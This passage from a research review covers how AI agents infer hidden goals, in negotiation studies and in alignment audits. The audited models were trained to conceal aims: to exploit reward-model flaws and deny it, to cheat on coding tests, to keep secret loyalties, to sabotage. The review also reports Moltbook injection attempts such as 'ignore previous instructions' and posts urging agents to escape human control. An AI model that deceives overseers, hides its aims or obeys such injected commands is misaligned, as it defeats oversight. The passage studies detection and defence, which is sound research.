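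The sellers had taken in the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning and compared them with the other side's five most important preferences. Informed buyers exceeded 0.7 accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly but were also well ahead of uninformed ones. Since informed agents had the list in their prompts, this mostly shows that they read it. Agents without the list also did better than chance, but some of that requires no inference from the conversation, because every seller wants a higher price.

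The agents had trouble when they made offers. Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, usually without gaining on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost nothing in return, since the price differed by less than $1,000 on average from deals where the buyer gave way. The final price depended far more on the first price either side named than on how much the two sides cared about price.

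The prompts may partly explain the sellers' generosity. They instructed informed agents never to give away what the other side values "for free", but they also instructed all agents to treat making a deal as important and to seriously consider reasonable offers. Following the general instructions would make a seller more accommodating.

Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents plan an exchange before every offer by naming something to give and something to demand in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 allowance for the old car. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible exchanges, but the seller's reversed the increase in the allowance that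 the buyer had asked for.

What the buyer wanted was in these sellers' prompts, but an observer who judged them by their deals might conclude that they did not know it. So if a model does not exploit hidden information, that is only weak evidence that it failed to infer it.

### Separating inference from action

Researchers can investigate why a model bargains badly by giving it the knowledge it lacks and seeing whether the result improves. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test built around this idea. The model bargains over a single price with a program whose reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden from it. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but doesn't influence them. Since the researchers know exactly how the program works, they can calculate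 how a near-ideal player would do against it.

The main score is the share of the available surplus that the model wins. If the buyer would pay up to $400 and the shop would sell for $300 or more, a price of $340 gives the buyer 60% of the surplus. Thirteen models played 1,800 negotiations each, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept. The models also had to state what they believed about the other side. The table shows some of their results, along with those of a simple rule that moves 30% of the way towards its own limit with each offer.

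| Player | Share of surplus | Deals made when possible | Error in stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 95.1% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 98.2% | 0.229 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 52.2% | 0.251 |
| 30% rule | 39% | 99.9% | – |

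Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but ranked ninth in surplus. Across the 12 models other than GPT-4o mini, the correlation between belief error and surplus is about −0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The correlation may be weak partly because belief error averages over reservation value, urgency and stance, while only the reservation value determines which prices the other side can accept.

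Zhang and colleagues then ran some models under two further conditions. In one, the model received the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the other side's hidden traits, updated every round. In the other, it learned the true traits. This splits the model's shortfall against the near-ideal player into three parts:

shortfall = gain from the exact probabilities + further gain from the truth + what remains

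The table gives each part as a share of the model's own shortfall. A negative number in the first column means the information made the model do worse, and a negative number in the last column means the model, once it knew the truth, did better than the near-ideal player.

| Model | Exact probabilities | The truth | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
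| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o mini has a clear belief-action gap, since it bargained almost as badly when it knew everything about the other side. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained very well when it knew the truth, but exact probabilities barely helped it. Either its own estimates were already good enough, or it can't bargain well when it has to consider several possibilities. A model that knows the truth has an advantage over the near-ideal player, which has to work with probabilities, so the middle column doesn't measure only weakness.

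The same method would work for a hidden instruction. An experimenter could tell some buyers' agents that the shop's agent has been instructed to sell warranties, and leave others to infer it. If both groups get equally good deals, better inference would not have helped the second group.

TERMS-Bench also found weaknesses in inference itself. The frontier models' stated beliefs didn't become more accurate over ten rounds, even though every round brought new evidence. All 13 models won 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less surplus when the other side's messages reflected its true stance than when the messages were neutral. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much when the other side sounds friendly and reacting badly to pressure. A shop could exploit the first tendency by having its agent sound warm.

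### Settling in the first round

A model may also stop negotiating before it has learned anything. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) had three models sell optional extras for a Mercedes to simulated buyers, in 7,500 negotiations per model, with up to five seller turns in each. The seller saw the extras' list price, their cost and a rough profile of the buyer, such as age and income bands, but not what the buyer would pay.

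| Seller | Deals | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 |
| Start high and concede | 72.7% | $14,774 |

The models sold to almost everyone, but the best of them earned barely more than a seller that made random offers. A rule that started at about 2.2 times the list price and came down slowly earned more than twice as much. Nearly all of the models' negotiations ended in the first round, so the models learned nothing from the buyers' reactions.

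However, the models may simply have charged about the list price. If the extras are drawn evenly from Lei's catalogue, their average list price is about $13,700, and they cost the seller half of that, so charging the list price would make a profit of about $6,850 per sale. DeepSeek V4 Flash made $6,816 per sale, so on average it charged roughly the list price. The simulated buyers were often willing to pay about twice the list price, which few real customers would do. The rule benefited from this without estimating anything about the individual buyer.

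Lei didn't ask the models what they thought the buyer would pay, so the low profits could come from underestimating the buyers or from preferring a quick and certain sale. Lei also switched off the models' reasoning in the main runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning earned $5,232 on average, but in only 100 negotiations. A longer explanation of the task reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's profit to $4,143.

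### Leaving the estimate to a program

If models update their beliefs poorly, a program can do it for them, as in several of the systems that infer goals from actions. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, applied this to negotiation. Their program keeps a list of hypotheses about another party's preferences. Each hypothesis h gives a weight to every issue and a value to every option. After each turn, the program updates the probability of h:

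P(h | offer, statement) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(statement | h) × P(h)

The program assumes that parties start with high demands and gradually concede, so an offer supports a hypothesis if, under that hypothesis, its value to the other party is close to the expected value for that stage. A language model turns each statement into a simple signal, such as "prefers issue x". The probability of that signal is the weight of issue x divided by the sum of all the weights.

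Konishi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 in a negotiation among six parties over a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The table shows how often all six parties agreed in 500 runs of each method, when every party estimated the others' preferences. The error is the mean squared error of the leading party's estimates.

| How the parties estimated preferences | All six agreed | Error |
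|---|---|---|
| Program with offers and statements | 62% | 159 |
| Program with offers only | 56% | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 estimated the values directly | 32% | 163 |
| No explicit estimate | 37% | – |

GPT-4.1's direct estimates were almost as accurate as the full program's, but they led to about half as many agreements, and to fewer than when no explicit estimates were used. A nearly correct estimate of what the others wanted was evidently not enough to produce a good proposal. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the full program did better because its accuracy was more even across the parties. That doesn't explain why the program that used only offers reached 56%, since its accuracy was the most uneven of the three. Estimates that change consistently from one round to the next may be easier to act on, but the study didn't test this.

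The method doesn't estimate reservation values, and it assumes that what the parties say is broadly true. In the bicycle shop, that assumption could mislead the buyer's agent. Suppose the agent considers two equally likely hypotheses about what matters to the shop. Under one, the warranty has a weight of 0.7 and delivery 0.3, and under the other the weights are reversed. The warranty actually matters more to the shop, but the shop's agent says that its main concern is delivery. The program raises the probability of the wrong hypothesis from 50% to 70%, and then to 84% if the shop's agent repeats the lie.

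Konishi and colleagues propose giving less weight to a party's statements when they don't fit its offers, but they haven't tested this. It would help against an agent whose offers contradict its statements, but not against one that makes both fit the same false story.

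## Questioning a model that conceals its aims

A buyer's agent that suspects the shop's agent of telling a false story can question it about its instructions and look for slips. AI companies have a similar problem with their own models, which may pick up unwanted aims in training and deny having them. To practise finding such aims, researchers train a model to have one and deny it, then ask people or another model to investigate, a process they call an alignment audit.

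These audits are the closest experiments to one agent questioning another about something it is hiding, but they differ from the bicycle shop case in two ways. Most targets got their aims from training rather than from instructions in a prompt. The auditors can also often do things no customer could, such as search the target's training data, read its internal activity, or write the first words of its reply and let it continue. A success rate therefore means little unless we know what access the auditor had.

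### Four teams and one hidden objective

Much of this work goes back to an experiment in Anthropic's March 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about the flaws through made-up documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models will score highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this aim.

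Four teams of researchers who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three traced its odd habits to the reward models. The fastest did so in 90 minutes with a tool that shows which concepts are active inside the model. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies. After more than 70 hours of combined work, it had identified fewer than 15% of the habits and had not found the aim behind them.

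Access to the training data probably helped more than access to the model's internals. One successful team agreed not to use the concept tool and in practice studied the model only by talking to it. But it could follow up odd names and phrases by searching the data, which led it to the made-up documents.

The chat-only team saw plenty of strange behaviour, and the model even rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But the team couldn't rule out that somebody had simply trained each habit separately. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams. A real unwanted aim is also unlikely to come with a small set of documents that explain it, as this one did.

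A later copy of the target was even harder to question. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B and had Claude try to get it to confess in three-turn conversations. Claude often succeeded before the target was trained to deny its secret and almost never afterwards, even when the researchers had told Claude the secret. When Claude already knew the secret, its failures reflected only how firmly the target denied it. However, the researchers had used the same kind of questioning to train the denials, so the target was well prepared for this questioner.

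### Letting a model investigate

Teams of people are slow, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so researchers began to use investigator agents, models that question another model and report its hidden behaviour. One such agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that the researchers had implanted in test models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a later test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their aims, so they were much easier to detect than a shop's agent with orders to keep a secret.

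AuditBench, the benchmark of models with implanted behaviours, is the largest test of investigators against targets that conceal their behaviours. Its main set has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents, and combined each with two ways of training the model to deny the behaviour. To train denials, they collected conversations in which a model had confessed and had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confession. They trained some targets only to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained others on both versions, with the confession marked as bad and the rewrite as good, and these targets concealed their behaviours better.

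The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The researchers told it that the target had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses. They ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, so every percentage in the table covers 896 runs. "With a helper" means another model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the investigator read the results.

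| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
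| Pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 35.5% figure is closest to what one agent could achieve against another, but it is still somewhat high because the investigator could add text to the target's system prompt, which a customer cannot do, and could start unlimited new conversations.

The best tool gave the target raw text to continue instead of questioning it in conversation. A model that has learned its behaviour from documents tends to produce text similar to those documents when prompted this way. On targets trained on documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training in denial and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on targets trained on example conversations. A customer normally cannot use this tool, because the shop's software formats every message as a chat.

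### What plain conversation exposed

Most of the behaviours that investigators found by chatting show up in ordinary replies. Investigators reliably noticed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. In 60 of 64 runs, they also identified a target's strong concern for animal welfare.

If investigators found the other three behaviours about as often, these four would account for three quarters of all the successes with plain chat. Investigators would then have found the remaining ten in only about one run in eight. One of those ten was deferring to users who are wrong, which investigators found in 17 of 64 runs.

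Behaviours with a narrow trigger were much harder to find. One target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so an investigator would see nothing odd unless it claimed to work there and compared the replies with those other people get. Plain chat rarely exposed the behaviour. But when a tool had the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target invented users from Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of posing as one. With that tool and a helper, investigators succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this target and 14 of 16 on another.

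A shop's hidden instruction to its sales agent could apply to every customer or only to some. If the agent pushes the warranty on everyone, a few conversations should reveal the instruction. If it gives discounts to people but not to other agents, a buyer's agent would see only refusals unless it posed as a person.

### Evidence the investigator did not use

Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also gave each tool's output to a model without an investigation and checked whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. They suggest three causes for the gap.

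One problem was that investigators used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the investigator never tried it. When it could write the start of the target's replies, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. This explains why the same tools worked much better when another model supplied the inputs.

Tools could also distract the investigator. Investigators that read summaries of earlier conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as those with plain chat. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Pushing a target towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and investigators followed these false leads.

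The remaining cause is that thinking of the right explanation is harder than recognising it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. A tool that reads internal activity showed concepts related to competitive programming, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target gets peppier as a conversation continues. The summaries described this directly, but investigators still mistook it for sycophancy.

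Here the investigator has the evidence but never forms the right estimate, like the models in twenty questions that had narrowed the field to one or two cities and couldn't name the right one. This failure comes earlier than the belief-action gap in negotiation, where a model has an estimate and doesn't act on it. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of December 2026. The 35.5% result comes from one small investigator and doesn't establish a limit on what questioning can achieve.

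### Ten guesses and a judge

The success rate also depends on the scoring, which requires only one correct guess in ten. If exactly one guess is right in each successful run, a guess picked at random from the ten would be right only 3.6% of the time with plain chat. The investigator's favourite guess might be right much more often, but the 35.5% success rate doesn't show how often. A buyer's agent could use all ten guesses to decide what to ask next, but it has to settle on one before it makes an offer.

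The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees the true behaviour alongside the guesses and has instructions not to accept vague or general observations. This makes the test stricter, because an investigator that reports "cares about animals" could fail if the target's behaviour is to withhold information from users who might harm animals.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of answers from an AuditBench target and had it describe the target's hidden behaviour in a single guess. They used the 14 targets that were trained on documents and had the weaker training in denial, with a system prompt that told them not to deny having a goal. From 20 answers, Sonnet got at least the topic right 80% of the time. Even from 50 answers, it described the exact behaviour only 62% of the time.

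Prasanna and colleagues also tested the auditor on an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour, a check that the AuditBench figures lack. Under the same system prompt, the auditor correctly reported no hidden behaviour in only 8% of attempts. It usually reported that the model secretly aimed to keep users engaged, because the model had made up that aim when pressed to name a goal. With gentler system prompts, the auditor still reported a hidden behaviour about half the time.

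False alarms like these would be a serious problem in a market where most agents have nothing to hide. Suppose one shop agent in ten has a hidden aim, and a prober reports one in 90% of those agents and in 50% of the others. When it reports a hidden aim, it will be right only 17% of the time:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.17

An investigator can also describe a target accurately and still get no credit. After an early round of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some targets continued past the end of their own replies and invented the user's next message. This behaviour, caused by an error in the training data, appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so the figures above come from the corrected versions. But a planted behaviour is never the only unusual thing about a model,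 and an investigator can't be sure which one the researchers planted.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

The AuditBench investigators knew that a behaviour existed but had no hint of its topic. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied how much the auditor knew. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open model, to favour one politician, but only with users who held certain views. The models showed this favouritism in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never in others.

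With each of five techniques, the researchers used ten prepared inputs and sampled three replies to each. They varied the auditor's knowledge as follows:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the condition that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the condition | 17% |

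The 17% figure is rough because it comes from five replies out of 30. An automated auditor that could adapt its questions did no better in the first three rows. Even knowing the trigger didn't help, presumably because the auditor would also have had to bring up the right politician.

When the automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, it observed loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three trained models, but it also got loyal-looking replies in 70% of its audits of the smallest model without any such training. An auditor with enough hints can apparently lead a model into the behaviour it is looking for. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors different resources, such as a codebase, and according to its subtitle, what they elicit "can be sensitive" to this context.

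A buyer's agent has an advantage over these auditors because it knows roughly what a shop might want to hide, so it can ask about discounts, warranties and preferred brands. But an instruction unrelated to the sale would be as hard to find as the loyalty was.

### Secrets and kinds of access

Some studies make it possible to compare types of access on the same secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information without revealing it. There were three kinds:

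- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word such as "gold" and never says it.
- **The user's gender.** The model answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, and denies knowing.
- **A coded instruction.** The prompt contains an order, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The model follows the order but won't reveal it.

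The auditors were chosen to be weaker than their targets. Gemma 3 4B had one guess at the word or the gender, and Llama 3.1 8B had five guesses at the instruction. Each was told what kind of secret to look for and guessed from a single exchange.

| Access | What the auditor received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, everyday requests | The target's reply | The reply could give the secret away, for example through hints |
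| Chat, direct demands for the secret | A disclosure or a refusal | A refusal gave the auditor nothing to work with |
| Control over the start of a reply or of the user's message | The target's continuation | Over 90% success for the gender and the coded instruction, much less for the word |
| Internal activity | Words or concepts active inside the target | Usually better than the reply alone, but less effective than controlling the text |

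Controlling the text probably works so well because training taught the target to refuse when answering a question as the assistant. The target is less inclined to refuse when its reply has already begun as a disclosure or when it is writing as the user. The secret word was an exception because training had suppressed the word itself, and results improved when the researchers had the target say it in another language.

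Of the three, only the coded instruction is in the target's prompt, so it is the closest to a shop's hidden instruction. The researchers chose an auditor that couldn't read Base64, because a stronger one could have decoded the instruction. In the shop, the buyer's agent wouldn't see the instruction in any form.

These results also provide little evidence about how well a good questioner could do by conversation alone, because the auditors were small models and had only one exchange. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets over several turns.

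### The same denial, true and false

An auditor with access to the target's internals can sometimes detect differences that conversation can't reveal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had two models deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the denials looked alike, so nobody could have told from the text which model was lying.

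The researchers then read the models' internal activity with a probe trained mainly on other kinds of lies. Given one false denial and one honest one, the probe scored the false one as more suspicious 99.5% of the time. At a threshold chosen in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The models evidently represent the difference internally even when they write the same thing. A buyer's agent that is told "I have no special instructions" can't use such a probe, because it sees only the other agent's text.

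Auditors can also distinguish models that behave alike by training them a little further. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of adjustable values on examples of a suspected behaviour. This revealed whether the model already had the behaviour, even when ordinary tests could not and the auditor didn't know what triggered it. But the auditor first needs to suspect the right behaviour, and that was a large part of the difficulty in AuditBench.

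### Teaching the target to confess

Researchers can also make the target more honest instead of improving the questions. In *Spilling the Beans*, the study with the hidden order to book American Airlines, Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In each one, the model answers a question, correctly or incorrectly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. None mentions hidden objectives.

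The researchers then gave the model tasks with and without a secret objective in its system prompt, and asked it the same questions after each one. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of runs with a secret objective in which the model admits it).

Li and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.98 after the training. A model would get that score if it admitted to a hidden objective in 97 of 100 runs that had one and falsely reported one in 1 of 100 runs that didn't, for a precision of 97/98 and a recall of 97/100. Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, so its recall and F1 were both 0.

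An F1 score of 0 is worse than always guessing that there is a hidden objective, which would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The score can fall this low because it is based on the target's answer, whether or not the prober believes it. The same questions produced both 0 and 0.98, so the difference comes from the target's honesty rather than the prober's skill, although the form and order of the questions did affect how much the model disclosed.

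The trained model also revealed the content of its objective, though less completely. Questioning recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. The model still made these disclosures on three of the four tasks when it also had a harmless cover story to tell.

Further tests suggest that the training teaches the model to report what it believes. The effect largely disappeared when the model learned to admit errors researchers had written for it rather than its own. It also mostly disappeared on hard questions that GPT-4.1 reliably gets wrong, if the training had the model label its answers by the facts rather than by its own beliefs.

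But some of the effect may be disobedience rather than honesty. A model that confesses disobeys its system prompt, and the trained model was generally less likely to follow its system prompt when a user contradicted it (61% of the time, down from 72%). Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, but they acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the two.

Untrained models also differ a lot in how much they disclose. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details under ordinary questioning, and all of them when the researchers wrote the start of its reply. When a cover story was available, the share revealed with the second method fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks.

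A copy of GPT-4.1 that only monitored the agents' work detected almost none of the hidden objectives. The researchers had picked tasks where such monitors tend to fail, so the result isn't a fair measure of how well monitoring works in general.

Li and colleagues also left the agent unchanged and trained only a copy, which then answered questions about the agent's finished work. The copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, but it recovered fewer details and no longer resisted the cover stories. It also needs the agent's context, which includes the prompt containing the objective, so anyone who can use this method could read the objective directly. The method would be more useful for trained-in aims, which are not written down anywhere, but the study did not test these.

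Prasanna and colleagues did test trained-in aims, with a different kind of copy. They trained ordinary Llama models to imitate AuditBench targets' answers to everyday requests. The copies learned about the hidden behaviour faster than they learned to deny it. Under the system prompt that forbids denials, the targets confessed in 22% of answers on average, and the copies in 65%. The copies' figure comes from the best point in each one's training, which favours them somewhat. Removing from the training data every answer that openly displayed the behaviour made no significant difference.

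In principle, a customer could collect a shop agent's answers in the same way. But the researchers mostly trained the copies on the targets' output probabilities as well as their words, and training on text alone worked less well. The gains also largely disappeared when the copy was a smaller Llama model with different starting weights. A customer would need thousands of answers and the model the shop's agent was built from, which its developer may never have released.

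## Agents that question each other in deployment

A shopper's agent doesn't have an auditor's special tools, so it has to rely on conversation. Agents with different owners are starting to have such conversations outside experiments, in inboxes, on customer service lines and on a social network for agents.

### Where agents meet

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Muse reads its user's email, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). It can also call customer service (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

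OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, later in September, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices an increase in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. In the US, a Dot can also buy things if the user approves each purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

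Muse agents can't reach each other inside Meta's system, because each runs on its own isolated virtual machine. They could still meet other agents through ordinary channels, such as when Muse calls a company whose phone line an AI answers. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy one into a thread to schedule a meeting. If two people on the same thread do this, each Dot will have instructions from its user that the other can't see, such as "put this client off until January". It isn't clear how often personal agents already deal with other agents rather than with people and websites.

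### Nine days on Moltbook

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a forum where agents post and their owners are only supposed to read. Meta agreed to buy it in March (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Garcia counted about 185,000 active agents and more than 4 million posts (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026).

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the first nine days, when 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. A pattern-matching program flagged 15,915 attacks and classed 61.5% as attacks through programming interfaces, 31.9% as social engineering (manipulating an agent by persuasion) and 3.7% as prompt injection (planting commands in text that another agent will read). The study concludes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection.

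These percentages count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and depend heavily on the search patterns. A second scan in the same study found 5,105 attempts at manipulation, such as "ignore previous instructions", a standard form of prompt injection. The first program had classified only roughly 590 cases as manipulation, so the second count is nearly nine times as high.

As further evidence, the study reports that posts urging agents to break free of human control were the most popular on the site. The top post scored 730,718, or about 27 votes for every agent in the dataset. Another post explained how to cast many votes at once, so the scores may not reflect how many agents found the message persuasive. The researchers' analysis of replies measures success more directly. Of the replies to attacks, 4.9% complied, 7.5% warned others or reported the post, and 17.0% discussed it as philosophy.

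One of the posts was a real probe, with a hidden command for any agent that read it to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and its username. An agent that obeyed would have revealed that it follows commands in other agents' text, but not what its owner had told it to do.

Longer questioning was rare. Zhang and colleagues found 148,273 pairs in which one agent had replied to the other, but replies went both ways in only 4.1% of them. In a larger dataset of 148,000 agents over a month, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found replies in both directions in 2.9% of pairs. An agent learns nothing from a question that goes unanswered, so Moltbook provides little evidence of how well agents question each other, despite its size.

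Some agents disclosed information without much questioning. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like keys to software services, and 6,128 references to system prompts and to SOUL.md, a file that holds an agent's identity. But an agent can mention either without revealing its contents, so the second number isn't a count of leaked instructions.

### From posts back to instructions

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed posts by 47,379 Moltbook agents and inspected OpenClaw, the software most of them run on. They concluded that an agent's output depends mainly on its identity files, behavioural instructions and how the software assembles its context. If so, an agent's posts should contain evidence of its instructions.

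Working back from an agent's comments to its instructions is harder than predicting the comments. The agent's context also contains stored memories and the post it is answering, so a gloomy comment may only reflect a gloomy thread. Dube and colleagues also classed 47.9% of comments as having little substance, such as greetings, promotion and stock replies. These fit almost any instructions, so they reveal very little about the agent's own.

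Feng and colleagues compared what agents wrote with the descriptions in their public profiles. They counted a post or comment as a match if it was closer in meaning to its author's description than 95% of randomly paired posts and descriptions were. Chance would produce a match 5% of the time. They found that 11.03% of comments matched, but only 5.83% of posts did.

This doesn't contradict Dube and colleagues, because an agent's public profile is separate from its private instructions. In Feng and colleagues' dataset, 57.2% of all posts were commands for creating or trading a digital token. An agent that posts them may be doing what its owner ordered, even if its profile describes a lover of poetry. An agent's repeated behavior across unrelated threads is probably a better guide to its instructions than its description of itself. To test this, researchers would need to have readers guess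 an agent's instructions from its posts, then check the guesses against its private files.

### Asking questions while keeping secrets

A personal agent often has to find out what others know without revealing what its user wants to keep private. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities together in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents each. In one scenario, agents for a manager, HR and finance plan layoffs, and the HR agent must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

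Each agent's prompt lists the facts it may state publicly, the facts it may share only in private messages, and its secrets. The prompt doesn't list what to ask. The agent has to work that out from its general objective and a guide to who knows about which subject. All agents in a scenario ran on the same model, either without help or with one of three aids:

- **Privacy checklist:** before each message, the agent reviews its goals, the choice between a public and a private message, and the risk of a leak.
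- **Coach:** before each turn, a separate call to the same model analyses what the other agents know, want and think of this one.
- **Belief record:** the agent keeps notes on what the others know and want, and updates them as messages arrive.

The table shows the rate of critical privacy violations, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Model | No aid | Privacy checklist | Coach | Belief record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
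| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.6% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 17.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.5% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's rate without an aid as 9.9%. The coach and the belief record, which make the agent consider other minds, helped GPT-4o and Llama a lot. GPT-5, the best model overall, instead leaked least with the plain checklist. Qwen and DeepSeek may have had low rates partly because they communicated poorly. Both sometimes sent messages to recipients who didn't exist, and an agent that shares less has fewer chances to leak.

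The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o had improved simply because it was keeping notes. They gave it a record of the same structure and length about its own plans instead of other agents' beliefs. Violations fell to 7.1% with this record and to 2.7% with the belief record, so about two thirds of the improvement came from modelling the other agents.

But GPT-4o was better at asking questions when it kept notes on its own plans. Its score for asking the right agent through the right channel was 0.33 out of 1 with those notes, 0.27 with the belief record and 0.15 with no aid. An agent evidently needs to track what it is missing as well as what others know.

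Asking for information was the weakest skill for every model in the main comparison, with scores from 0.13 to 0.32. In 79.8% of the failures, the agent never asked for the relevant fact. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because the score ignores facts that other agents volunteer. GPT-5 asked for little but still scored near the maximum for how quickly it got its information. A buyer's agent can't rely on being told what it needs, since a shop's agent won't volunteer the lowest price it would accept.

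The scenarios also labelled every secret. A Dot with access to somebody's inbox would often have to decide for itself what is private.

### A teammate with a hidden aim

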